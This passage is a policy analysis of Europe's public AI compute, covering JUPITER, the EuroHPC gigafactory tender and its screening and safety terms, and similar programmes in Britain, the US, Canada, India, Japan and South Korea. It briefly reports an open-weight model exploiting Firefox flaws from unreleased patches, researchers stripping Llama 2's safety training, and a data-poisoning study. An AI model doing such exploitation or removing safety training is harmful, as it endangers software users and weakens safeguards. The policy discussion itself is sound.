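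Companies seem to plan for this. From 2019 to 2025, their largest supercomputers were consistently about ten times as powerful as the largest training runs required, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. A European developer who kept the same margin on JUPITER would train on about 2,400 chips and leave the rest for experiments and other work. In the 122 days shown in the table, those chips would complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half the size of the one that produced GPT-4 in 2023.

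Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, compared sites by how many GPT-4-scale models each could train in a month. JUPITER can train one, while the largest site in December 2025 could train more than 20. Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to reach 225 by the end of 2027.

Epoch AI's best guess is that Anthropic had 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so all of JUPITER would have added 2% to its compute. It would have added 1.4% to OpenAI's. Neither company would have found that capacity hard to replace. Google's TPU shipments alone now add the equivalent of JUPITER's capacity in a little over a day. In the leverage test, V is small and s is close to one, so a threat to withdraw the machine would not persuade either company to delay a release.

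### The shrinking public share

In early 2019 the world's leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at a US government laboratory in Tennessee. Governments and universities owned about 60% of the AI supercomputer performance in the *Trends in AI Supercomputers* sample that year. By March 2025 they owned about 15%, companies owned about 80%, and the rest had mixed ownership. The largest known public machine, El Capitan in California, had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus.

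Public investment continued, but private machines improved faster. The leading public machines became 1.9 times as powerful each year, while the leading private ones became 2.7 times as powerful. Epoch AI finds nearly the same difference in total capacity, which grew each year to 1.8 times its previous size in the public sector and 2.7 times among companies. If both rates have held since March 2025, the public share is now about 8%.

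The sample covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputers, so these shares are imprecise. They probably overstate the public share, because governments publish details of their machines and companies often do not. The public share also includes American and Chinese government machines, and the EU's public machines are a much smaller part of the total.

The sample contained about 50,000 H100-equivalents in the EU, public and private, in March 2025, compared with 850,000 in the United States and 110,000 in China. The true totals are probably five to ten times higher in each case. JUPITER added capacity equal to almost half of the sample's EU total, but only about 0.15% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating worldwide at the end of 2025.

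In a more recent count based on chips, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The EU shares the remaining 18% with the rest of the world, including Britain, Japan, India and the Gulf states.

### How the gap moves during construction

A public project usually fixes its size years before anyone can use it, while the rest of the world keeps building. New AI computing capacity now doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a site whose planned size stays the same shrinks relative to new capacity by a factor of four after 18 months and ten after 30.

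EuroHPC JU allows a gigafactory up to 18 months from contract signing to opening, when a large site must have at least 40,000 H100-equivalents. Once the next EU budget provides the money, the operator has up to 12 more months to reach 100,000. Relative to the new capacity the world is adding, 40,000 chips after 18 months are equivalent to 10,000 at signing. If the expansion directly follows the opening, the same is true of 100,000 chips after 30 months, so the expansion would more than double the site but leave its relative position unchanged.

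Other measures of growth make the comparison worse for Europe. The total stock of AI compute has grown faster than new additions, multiplying by 3.3 each year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The capacity of the largest single site has also doubled about every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI expected SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 and projected from known construction plans that a Meta site would reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If EuroHPC signs its first contracts in mid-2027, the first gigafactories may not open until the end of that year, and the deadline for opening them would be the end of 2028.

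EuroHPC plans to select up to seven sites, four with at least 75,000 H100-equivalents when complete and three with at least 100,000. Even if all seven are built, their combined minimum is 600,000, which is less than Prometheus alone had in May 2026. Private investors may build beyond the minimum, but the EU's contribution to each site is capped, whatever the site's size.

EuroHPC JU set a deadline of 3 December 2026 for bids to build the large sites. In November it extended the deadline for the medium-sized ones to 4 February 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures. At the frontier's current pace of growth, a two-month delay reduces a site's size relative to the frontier by about 14%.

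The pace may not last. Growth in new capacity was about sixfold in 2023 and has been about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. If the doubling time lengthened to 18 months, a site that took 18 months to build would lose less ground, but its size relative to the frontier would still halve between signing and opening.

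### A gap in chips and a gap in models

The hardware comparison so far describes the compute gap, which is the difference in how many operations two parties can perform. The capability gap, the difference in what their models can do, is related but can be much narrower, and defenders of public compute have good reasons to emphasize this.

Anthropic's disclosure supports the view that the scarce resources are knowledge and people. If better algorithms let a company reach the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a European laboratory with equally good algorithms could do the same on a machine the EU already has. interface likewise criticises the EU's gigafactory plan for focusing so heavily on expanding compute.

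Even the leading developers are looking beyond compute for ways to measure progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI had published its own record the month before. Loss is closer to capability than a count of operations, because it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger machines. But it doesn't cover the later stage of training, in which a model learns through trial and error to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan considers this one of its drawbacks as a basis for limits.

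Open models narrow the gap further. Running one takes only a few dozen chips, so a European user's access to capable AI depends on the best model available for download and hardly at all on how fast JUPITER can train one. Such models can do difficult technical work. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 broke into six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The model studied security patches that had not yet reached users and worked out how to attack the flaws they fixed.

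This helps a public laboratory only to a limited extent. Frontier developers discover their best algorithms by running experiments on very large fleets of chips, and they keep those algorithms secret. When a method does become public, the companies can also apply it to their own larger machines, so everyone improves and the order stays much the same. Some methods also work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that saves only a tenth of the compute in a small run but quadruples the efficiency of a run 100,000 times larger. A laboratory that can only do small runs might test such a technique and wrongly discard it.

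This last limit is probably less severe for JUPITER. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is ten times larger than one of 10²⁵, a far smaller gap than in Davidson's example, and most techniques that help at one of those sizes probably help at the other.

If small machines can train frontier models, the case for governing AI through its chips weakens, because many more organisations have 24,000 chips than have a million. backslashN drew this conclusion from Anthropic's disclosure and called it really bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Nesov was less worried, guessing that this year's advances had cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to about a third, in which case a model as good as Fable 5.0 would still take around 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU faces a trade-off, because whatever makes JUPITER more useful for training also makes control over large machines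 less effective at restraining others.

### What machines of this size are good for

JUPITER gives Europe little bargaining power, but it is a very capable computer. Most of the AI models that scientists use are far smaller than a frontier language model. Training the protein model AlphaFold 2 would occupy the whole machine for under three hours. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's video generator Movie Gen took slightly under 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which JUPITER could complete in less than 12 days.

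JUPITER could also train large language models, though not the largest. By Epoch AI's estimates, it could repeat the training of Mistral Large 2, a French model from 2024, in 26 days and that of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B in 46. (The Mistral estimate is rough because Epoch AI inferred it partly from test scores, a method that is typically wrong by a factor of about two.) Both models are now well behind the frontier, but a team that started today with current methods would get a much better model from the same number of operations. A language model for law, medicine or a smaller European language can also be useful without outperforming Claude.

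Adapting an existing open model takes even less compute, because the compute-heavy first stage of training is already complete. A specialist version may need only a tiny fraction of the original compute. An ordinary allocation of a few months can easily cover that, but not a training run of 70 million chip-hours.

Running models takes even less computing power. If one copy of a large model occupies about 48 chips, JUPITER could run 500 copies at once, each serving many users. A university group could use one copy to study how an open model behaves, or to look for ways to make it misbehave, and leave 99.8% of the machine to others.

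## What public money buys in an AI gigafactory

The planned AI gigafactories would give Europe computers several times the size of JUPITER, but EuroHPC will not own them. Private consortia will build and run the sites, and the EU and national governments will buy a share of the computing time. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) provides the legal basis. In January, it added Article 12b, on gigafactories, to EuroHPC's founding rules. EuroHPC published the tender, with the detailed terms, on 30 July.

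According to the regulation's preamble, the next generation of frontier models are expected to need at least three to four times as many chips as the best AI factory has. EuroHPC applied this rule of thumb to JUPITER to set minimum site sizes of 75,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### Renting instead of owning

Article 12b allows the EU to support a gigafactory in two ways. EuroHPC can pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment upfront and own that share for at least five years. Or it can commit to buying computing time worth up to the same amount. Either way, national governments must at least match the EU's money, and the consortium pays for everything else, including the building, electricity and staff.

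In guidance before the tender, EuroHPC JU expected bidders to choose between the two. The July tender allows the public side only to buy computing time. It will pay in instalments over five years, starting once the site has passed a technical audit and opened. If a consortium runs late, the public side has to wait but loses little money. The guaranteed income also helps the consortium borrow, which is why EuroHPC JU calls the public sector an "anchor customer".

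Chips lose value quickly, and renting leaves much of that risk with the consortium. When a site expands, EuroHPC will update the price per unit of performance with this formula:

new price = 0.8 × old price × (change in inflation index) × (change in cloud price index) + 0.2 × old price

If the inflation index rises by 10% while cloud rental prices halve, the new price is 0.8 × 1.1 × 0.5 + 0.2, or 64% of the old one. But the hours in the first contract keep their original price for five years, so the public could pay more than the market rate for them.

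Renting has other disadvantages. Under the earlier guidance, the instalments were to cover the consortium's cost of capital, so they would add up to more than an upfront payment. Renting also leaves the public without an asset. If EuroHPC had owned chips and later handed them to the consortium, Article 12b would have converted their remaining value into more computing time for the EU. A customer also has less control than an owner, because it can decide how to use the hours it has bought but not who else uses the machines.

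### One billion euros now, four billion later

EuroHPC plans four medium-sized sites and three large ones, each built in two phases. The table gives each site's minimum size and the EU's payment, which national governments must at least match.

| | Medium-sized site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| First phase, EU payment (firm) | €100 million | €200 million |
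| Complete site, H100-equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Second phase, EU payment (provisional) | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

The firm payments for all seven sites total €1 billion, and the provisional ones total €4 billion. The provisional payments depend on the EU budget for 2028–2034 and on the creation of a successor to EuroHPC. Each consortium must also have met its obligations in the first phase.

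In EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), officials expected up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments to attract more than €20 billion in private investment. Together, these sums would roughly pay for seven sites at €4–5 billion each, EuroHPC's minimum cost estimate.

A medium-sized site would start out barely larger than JUPITER. EuroHPC counts each chip in Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks as 7.26 H100s, so a site would need far fewer physical chips than its H100 total. About 3,400 Vera Rubin chips would meet the first-phase minimum for a medium-sized site, and about 13,800 would complete a large one. Consortia may build more than the minimum, but they will get no more public money than the amounts in the table.

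### What a €5 billion site would provide

If a consortium spends €5 billion on computing equipment for a large site and installs 100,000 H100-equivalents, the EU may pay 17% of that cost, or €850 million. National governments would normally add another €850 million, and can pay more than the EU only if they follow the state-aid rules. Article 12b makes access proportional to payment, so the combined €1.7 billion would give the EU and national governments access to 34% of the site, an average of 34,000 H100-equivalents.

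That is the legal maximum, and the EU may pay less because the project is divided into phases. If the cost is proportional to the number of chips, the first 40,000 H100-equivalents cost €2 billion. Seventeen per cent of this is €340 million, but the EU will pay only €200 million in the first phase. It could then pay 17% of the remaining €3 billion, or €510 million, and more if officials let it make up the earlier shortfall.

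| Case | EU pays | National governments pay | Public share | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal maximum | €850 million | €850 million | 34% | 34,000 |
| 17% limit applied to each phase separately | €710 million | €710 million | 28% | 28,400 |
| First phase only (€2 billion of equipment) | €200 million | €200 million | 20% | 8,000 |

The EU has committed money only for the bottom row. At a medium-sized site with €5 billion of equipment, the EU could pay at most €500 million in total, so the public share would be 20% even after both phases.

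The hourly price could reduce the public share further. Over five years, 100,000 H100-equivalents provide 4.38 billion chip-hours. For €1.7 billion to buy 34% of them, the price would have to be €1.14 an hour. If every customer paid that, the consortium would recover the cost of its computing equipment but have nothing left for the building, electricity, staff or profit. At €2 an hour, €1.7 billion would buy about 19% of the time, equivalent to 19,400 H100s. Bidders have a reason to offer discounts, because price counts for a quarter of their final score, but paying a third of the equipment cost is still unlikely to get the public a third of the computing time.

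Only part of the public time is for building models. At large sites, 60% of the hours in the first contract are for platforms on which people develop and train models, and 40% are for ready-made AI services, mainly for public offices and small companies. (At medium-sized sites, the split is half and half.) In the first-phase example above, this leaves 4,800 H100-equivalents for development, a fifth of JUPITER.

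Control over the public computing time is also divided. EuroHPC's Governing Board, on which the Commission and the participating countries sit, sets the conditions for the EU's half. National governments manage and allocate the other half, according to EuroHPC JU. A condition on all the public time would therefore need those governments' agreement.

### Bids and doubts

EuroHPC first set a deadline of 12 November 2026 for all bids, then moved it to 3 December for large sites and 4 February 2027 for medium-sized ones. Some governments needed the extra time because a bid cannot win without committed funding from the host country. When EuroHPC announced the February date, it also discarded every bid already in its system, and consortia had to submit them again. It keeps bids confidential and publishes no list of bidders. In July it planned to choose the winners in early 2027, which now seems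 to leave little time to evaluate bids for medium-sized sites.

The consortia may not be able to get enough chips. EuroHPC accepts letters of intent from chip suppliers as evidence that a consortium can get what it needs. BTW Media, a trade outlet, objects that these letters do not fix a price or a delivery date, and that seven projects would be seeking very large quantities amid global competition for the newest chips. Public buyers have some protection because their payments start only when a site opens, but a site that opens a year late will still be further behind the frontier.

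Electricity may be a bigger problem. BTW Media's article cites a Commission analysis, reported by the Associated Press, which found that European power can be two to three times as expensive as American or Chinese power. The consortium will pay for the electricity but include the cost in the price of an hour of compute, so public money will buy fewer hours. In the second phase, EuroHPC will not let the price per unit of performance rise above the level in the original bid.

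EuroHPC also requires little experience from bidders. They must have built and run a data centre of at least 5 megawatts in the past three years, while a complete large site needs 150 megawatts. Evaluators can give more points to consortia that have done something comparable, but these points are only a small part of the score.

### Who may use the site

Each gigafactory will have a public governance body, composed of representatives of the Commission and of the governments that fund the site. The consortium manages the business, but it needs this body's prior approval for:

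1. access agreements with organisations from outside the EU that might raise concerns about the Union's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security;
2. substantial changes to the site's legal structure, finances or control, such as a new ultimate owner or the removal of critical equipment from the EU;
3. a significant change in the site's strategic purpose.

The operator must also screen everyone who asks for access. The governance body will monitor who uses the site and how well the screening works, and may suggest stricter measures. At EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) in June, officials said that users could come only from "like-minded countries", the same ones whose companies may bid. The list in the July tender omits China and Russia but includes Britain, India, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, so nationality alone would not keep out OpenAI or Anthropic.

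Hyperscalers are exempt from some of the rules. A gigafactory must generally meet sovereignty conditions: EU law must apply to its operations, its operational data must stay in the EU, and the operator's qualified staff must run the critical systems from within the EU. A hyperscaler that rents part of the site may run that part in its own way and sell services on it without meeting these conditions, but its customers must still pass the screening. If Microsoft rented 30,000 chips and resold the time to OpenAI, OpenAI would have to pass the screening before using them, but Microsoft could offer the service on its usual terms.

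The exception makes financial sense because a new site needs large customers quickly, and hyperscalers are the most obvious ones. EuroHPC also asks bidders for a plan to widen their customer base and for European-controlled software to be running within four years of opening. In the meantime, a large part of a "sovereign" gigafactory could in practice be an American cloud.

Governments will buy at most about a third of a site's computing time, but their screening rule covers every user, including the hyperscalers' customers. They could insist on this because they wrote it into the terms before anyone had won a contract.

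### Safety in the award criteria

EuroHPC JU's tender specifications require each project to comply with the AI Act. This requirement adds little, because the Act already applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they train them.

Beyond that, the specifications place no safety duty on the developers who use a gigafactory. A company that trains a model there does not have to test it for dangerous abilities, admit outside evaluators, report incidents or delay a release. The operator does not have to tell the authorities about unusually large training runs either. Any further duty on the operator would have to be in the model framework contract, a separate annex whose terms bidders accept when they bid.

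Bidders can earn points for offering safety services, including "AI guardrails" (typically filters that block harmful requests and answers), "safety compliance tools" and ways to audit a system against the AI Act. These are among the ready-made services, which together account for up to 6.25 of the 100 points in the final score. A ministry could use the guardrails to keep its chatbot from giving dangerous advice, but no developer has to apply them to a model it trains on the site.

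Bidders can also earn up to 3 of the 100 points for "trustworthiness", which in this tender mostly means computer security. Evaluators look at encryption, security certificates, backups and protection from foreign legal demands, as well as the quality of user support. Security is a safety practice because it makes a model's weights harder to steal, and all of a site's users would benefit from it to some extent. But a frontier developer would probably demand good security from any data centre it rented.

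The gap probably reflects what lawmakers were worried about. In a note on the draft regulation, the Council of the European Union (2025) presented stricter rules for foreign consortium members as a defence against threats to the EU's strategic assets, autonomy and security. Its concern was foreign control of the site. Screening users by origin is a reasonable response to that concern but a poor one to the risk that an approved user trains a dangerous model.

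### Safety conditions that governments could add

EuroHPC could still attach safety conditions to the EU's share of the computing time, because Article 12b leaves the conditions for that share to the Governing Board. The board could, for instance, require an outside evaluation of any model trained on EU time with more than a certain amount of compute. It would have some means of checking, because operators must send it an audit report and data on the use of the EU's time every January.

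The regulation already sets one condition on what developers do with their models. The EU may award free computing time by competition to European projects that develop "open-frontier AI models", and the winners must make their models widely available. This has mixed effects on safety. Outside researchers can study an open model closely, but if its weights are available for download, the developer cannot recall them, and others can cheaply remove the safety training, as researchers did with Llama 2. The competition would therefore be a good first place to require developers to test their models before release.

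The idea that compute providers could help enforce AI rules predates the gigafactory plan. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed that these providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. They would secure their infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers were doing and act against those who broke the rules. Providers could tell whether a customer was training or running a model, and how much compute it had used, mostly from information they already have and without reading confidential data.

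A gigafactory's operator could do all of this. But Heim and colleagues wanted compute providers to have legal obligations. Customers would find it much harder to avoid a law that covers every provider in their country than a contract condition that applies at seven sites.

The condition would work best on users who get their time free. Under Article 12b these are public bodies, companies with certain EU-funded research projects, and small and fast-growing companies working on their own innovations. Suppose a start-up receives 2,000 H100-equivalents for a year and would otherwise have to pay €2 an hour for each, or about €35 million in total. If it could raise only enough money to replace 30% of that compute, refusing the condition would cost it roughly €25 million. It would readily agree to an evaluation that cost it €4 million. In the leverage test, q is close to one here because the company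 has to accept the condition before it gets any time.

A frontier developer has much less to lose. It would pay the full commercial price, so V is only the benefit it gets beyond that price, perhaps €50 million a year on a large contract. If it could replace 95% of this benefit elsewhere, refusing would cost it €2.5 million, and it would rent from another supplier rather than accept the same €4 million evaluation. In a severe chip shortage, it might be able to replace only 70%. Refusing would then cost €15 million, enough to make it accept the evaluation but far less than the €300 million cost of a release delay. Governments could not persuade it by offering their own hours either. Even at the legal maximum, the public share of all seven sites at their minimum size would be 204,000 H100-equivalents, about an eighth of what OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025.

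The Governing Board's conditions would not apply to commercial time. EuroHPC could have covered commercial time by writing a site-wide safety condition into the tender, as it did with screening. That condition would have bound every customer that stayed, but it might have driven away the large customers that the consortia need to finance construction.

The public governance body might also be able to require an American developer to agree to safety testing before approving its access agreement, at least where the body could argue that an untested model might threaten the Union's security. It is uncertain whether the regulation allows this, because it seems to have been written with foreign influence in mind. Refusing approval would also be awkward, because a site with one or two very large customers could hardly afford to lose one, and the governments on the body would have helped to pay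 for that site.

Safety conditions would therefore mainly bind European start-ups, universities and open-model projects, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could go elsewhere. The conditions could still be worthwhile, particularly if one of the open projects came close to the frontier. But even a modest evaluation can be a heavy burden for a small company, and some might prefer to pay for an ordinary cloud service. EuroHPC could avoid much of this burden by paying for the evaluations itself and running them on the same machines.

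## Public compute programmes outside the European Union

EuroHPC's gigafactory tender includes screening rules but no safety duties for the developers who will use the sites. Other governments that pay for AI chips have also had to choose whether to attach such duties. Britain, the United States, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea all run public compute programmes of some kind. California planned a public cloud in the same law that places safety duties on frontier developers.

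Most of these programmes have aims such as giving researchers free computing time, lowering costs for domestic companies or building a national model, rather than influencing OpenAI. This section therefore compares only how large each programme is, who owns the chips, who may use them, and whether a safety condition or any influence over a frontier developer followed.

### Britain's research machines

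The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the British government's free computing service for researchers and small companies. According to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, the service's main machine is Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. Dawn, in Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel chips. Universities run both machines with public money, and Isambard-AI cost £225 million (Olson, 2026, *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*).

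A GH200 contains one H100-class processor, so Isambard-AI has about 5,400 H100-equivalents, less than a quarter of JUPITER. On the assumptions used for JUPITER, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take the whole machine 54 days, and one of 10²⁶ about 18 months. No user gets the whole machine. First-time users can have up to 10,000 chip-hours and small companies 20,000. Until it closed to applicants in January 2026, a route for larger projects offered up to 150,000, enough for about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest awards, of up to a million hours, go to start-ups backed by the government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

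Projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit the country, and awards must comply with subsidy law. The government's guidance lists no safety condition. A public committee ranks applications by quality and checks them against government priorities. About three quarters of the computing time goes to academic research. For example, Oxford researchers are training AI to help create personalised cancer vaccines.

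By its own standards the programme has done well. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes a government-commissioned evaluation by the consultancy London Economics, which counted 414 projects at 43 universities. About two-fifths of users credited the service with a new product, service or innovation. In a May 2026 survey that Olson cites, 87% of Isambard-AI's users said they were doing work they could not have done without free access. Users may judge a free service generously, but Isambard-AI also runs at more than 90% of capacity, which is stronger evidence of demand and a level of use that Cloudwatt never reached.

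Estimates of the country's total needs are much less reliable. Salmon also covers a report in which the consultancy Technopolis estimates that current demand is 33–40 billion H100-hours a year and that national programmes meet about 15% of demand for advanced compute. Isambard-AI could supply at most 48 million hours a year, around a thousandth of the total, so the 15% estimate probably measures something different from the estimate of total demand.

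The machines have also not grown, while others have. In a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) gave the same chip counts for April 2026 as for July 2025. Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world supercomputer ranking in the year to November 2026, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. In June, however, Cambridge opened an upgrade called Zenith, which has about six times Dawn's performance. A £750 million AI supercomputer is due in 2030, according to *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026).

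The UK government has promised to expand its AI Research Resource (AIRR) at least twentyfold by 2030, which would give it about 110,000 H100-equivalents. If new AI capacity worldwide kept doubling every nine months, it would grow about a hundredfold in the five years from mid-2025. A twentyfold expansion would then leave the AIRR a fifth as large, relative to new capacity worldwide, as it was at the start. Slower global growth would reduce this decline, but growth would have to slow a lot before the AIRR's relative size increased.

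Of the governments with national programmes, Britain's comes closest to explicitly claiming that compute brings influence. In its 2025 compute roadmap, it argued that countries able to "deliver and direct" world-class compute will shape the future of AI. Hazell, who works for the centre that runs Isambard-AI, reports that Oliver Ilott, a senior official, similarly argued in June 2026 that investments like the new hardware plan would earn Britain a seat at the global table. Ilott also wants Britain to be the easiest country in which to deploy overseas models. Both could be sensible policies, but a government with the second aim is unlikely to threaten foreign developers with serious consequences, so q in the leverage test is low regardless of what the chips are worth.

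The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, used Isambard-AI for a joint study of data poisoning with the frontier developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Anthropic did not need British chips to do this research.

### American machines shared with industry

The United States has every major form of public compute, and private companies help supply most of it. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), launched in January 2024, gives academic researchers and students access to computers, data and models from many providers. The National Science Foundation, which leads the programme, says it has supported more than 800 projects. NAIRR was due to end in January 2026 but is becoming permanent. Its new operations centre in San Diego will receive $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026). That money pays for coordination and user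 support, and would buy few chips even if it were all spent on them.

More than 25 private partners contribute to the NAIRR, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Government Executive (2026). The agency can hardly use a company's own donation to pressure it into accepting a safety condition. If OpenAI leaves, it loses little, while researchers lose whatever it was contributing. The agency can still decide which projects to support, and some of those may study safety.

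The Department of Energy has much larger machines. In November 2025 President Trump put the department in charge of the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the mission had more than $5 billion in federal commitments and had chosen its first 278 projects. Its consortium had over 340 members, including 157 companies. Microsoft promised $60 million, most of it in credits for its own cloud and AI services.

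Lux, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, is one of the department's new shared machines. The chip company AMD paid part of the cost. Half of the 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node is a server with eight chips) go to the Genesis Mission, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility. The other half is for paying users, including AMD, which also recruits other partners for its reserved time. Lux has just over 4,000 chips, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents by 8-bit arithmetic speed. It entered the November 2026 ranking in 14th place, one above Isambard-AI.

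A customer must buy at least 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough to keep about 40 nodes busy. That suits a company that has a substantial project but does not want a long lease. For OpenAI, even the whole machine would add very little computing capacity.

The US Department of Energy has more ambitious plans at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. Its *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) promises Equinox, due in 2026 with 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and a later machine, Solstice, with 100,000. If each Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, Solstice would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents, ten times as many as JUPITER and a third of what Meta's Prometheus site had in May 2026. No other public machine in this comparison comes as close to frontier scale. But the department will share the investment and the computing power with Oracle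 and Nvidia, so it will not control all of that power, and it presented Solstice as a machine for scientists.

The American government made Anthropic, a frontier developer, withdraw its two most powerful models in 2026, and it used none of these machines to do so. In June it issued an export order that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own overseas staff, from using the models. Hazell recounts that Anthropic switched them off for every customer in the world and complained that it had received little detail and seen no evidence of a serious flaw. People can disagree about whether this made anyone safer. The government's power came from its legal authority over an American company, which it would have had even if Oak Ridge had owned no AI chips.

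### Subsidies in Canada and India

Canada is spending C$2 billion on AI compute. The Logic reports that C$700 million will help finance data centres and C$300 million will subsidise companies' computing bills. Most of the rest is for public machines. The industry department, ISED, offers about C$890 million over seven years to whoever designs, builds and runs a national supercomputer, according to its official call for applications, *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program*. The system must be in Canada and under Canadian governance. Companies and institutions had until 1 June 2026 to apply, according to the law firm Torys (2026).

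The subsidies, which didn't require a new building, have moved faster than the supercomputer. BetaKit's *Feds announce $66 million for 44 businesses through AI Compute Access Fund* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the government awarded C$66 million to 44 small and medium-sized businesses. That averages C$1.5 million each, enough to rent about 60 H100s for a year at US$2 per chip-hour, which can make a real difference to a start-up.

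The Canadian government made a much larger commitment to Cohere, the country's best-known developer of language models. It promised up to C$240 million towards a data centre built with the American cloud company CoreWeave, according to Lockwood in *Canadian sovereign AI*. A safety condition could have had more force in this deal than in any other Canadian one, because Cohere would find it hard to replace that much money. But Cohere is not a frontier developer, and the subsidy also brings business to an American provider.

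India subsidises access on a larger scale. Private data-centre companies own the chips, and the government's IndiaAI Mission pays part of the rental price for approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies. The scheme offered about 38,000 chips of various types by early 2026, and users could rent them for an average of less than a dollar an hour. The mission, which also pays for data and models, has a budget of about 100 billion rupees, or $1.14 billion, according to Singh and Sengupta. It also aims to help Indian companies such as Sarvam AI build models for the country's many languages.

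Singh and Sengupta, of the consultancy Accenture, use a simple planning model to argue that chips alone will not give India control over its AI models. They score a country's data capacity and compute capacity from 0 to 1. Its control over AI models rises with direct spending on them and with the product of the two scores. A country with 0.9 for compute and 0.2 for data gets a product of 0.18, while one with 0.5 for each gets 0.25, so the second country gains more although its scores add up to less. Singh and Sengupta assumed this relationship and did not estimate it from evidence, so the numbers only illustrate the argument. The argument is still plausible, since a cheap chip is of little use to a team without good Hindi or Tamil text to train on.

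The Indian scheme could in principle attach safety conditions to its discount. These conditions would affect the approved domestic companies that use the scheme, but not the foreign developers whose models are popular in India, because those developers do not depend on the discount.

### Japan's public cloud and South Korea's contest

Japan started early, in 2018, when AIST, a government research institute, opened the AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI) to rent AI computing to universities and companies. AIST owns the machine and sets the terms of use. The third version opened in January 2025 with 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, which do arithmetic at the same speed as H100s but have more memory. This makes it slightly larger than Isambard-AI. It is open to much the same kinds of users, but industry has a bigger role. ABCI has helped Japanese companies train their own language models, but no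 frontier developer depends on it.

South Korea uses its chips more forcefully, by making developers compete for computing power. The science ministry began a contest to build a national model, in which it chose five teams, supplied them with computing power and data, and planned to eliminate the weaker ones in stages. After the contest had begun, Nvidia announced in October 2025 that the country would get more than 260,000 of its chips. The government planned to deploy about 50,000 of them, and large companies most of the rest.

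The ministry dropped two teams when the first round ended in January 2026. One was Naver Cloud, part of one of the country's largest internet groups. Its model used pretrained parts of Qwen, a Chinese model, which broke the contest's rule on independence. Among the programmes compared here, this is the clearest case of a government withdrawing computing support because a developer broke a condition on how it built a model. A government could presumably enforce a rule about safety testing in the same way.

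When the ministry reopened a place in the contest, Naver declined to compete for it. The company has its own data centres and could carry on without the state's chips, so its s in the leverage test was high. A start-up in the same position might have retrained its model and entered again.

South Korea also imposes safety duties on developers, but through a separate law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers whose models took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train and meet further criteria must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. The duties apply because a company offers AI to Koreans, regardless of who owns the chips it trained on. The penalties are light, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000) and a grace period of at least a year before officials impose fines.

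### Why the programmes differ

The table includes California's plan for comparison. Its last column covers duties that arrived with the programme or beside it.

| Programme | Size | Who owns the chips | Main users | Safety duties on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Isambard-AI | 5,448 Nvidia chips | Public sector | Academics, some small firms | None |
| US, NAIRR | Pooled from many providers | Agencies, universities, companies | Academics, students | None |
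| US, Lux | Over 4,000 AMD chips | Energy Department, with AMD investment | Government science, paying partners | None |
| US, Solstice | 100,000 Nvidia chips planned | Shared with Nvidia and Oracle | Scientists, industry | None |
| Canada | Supercomputer planned, C$890 million | Builder still to be announced in June 2026 | Researchers, firms | None |
| India | About 38,000 chips | Private companies | Start-ups, researchers | None |
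| Japan, ABCI | 6,128 Nvidia chips | Public research institute | Universities, firms | None |
| South Korea | About 50,000 chips planned | Government and private companies | National-model teams, researchers, firms | Yes, under the AI Basic Act |
| California, CalCompute | Nothing built | State, if built | Researchers, the public | Yes, in another part of the same law |

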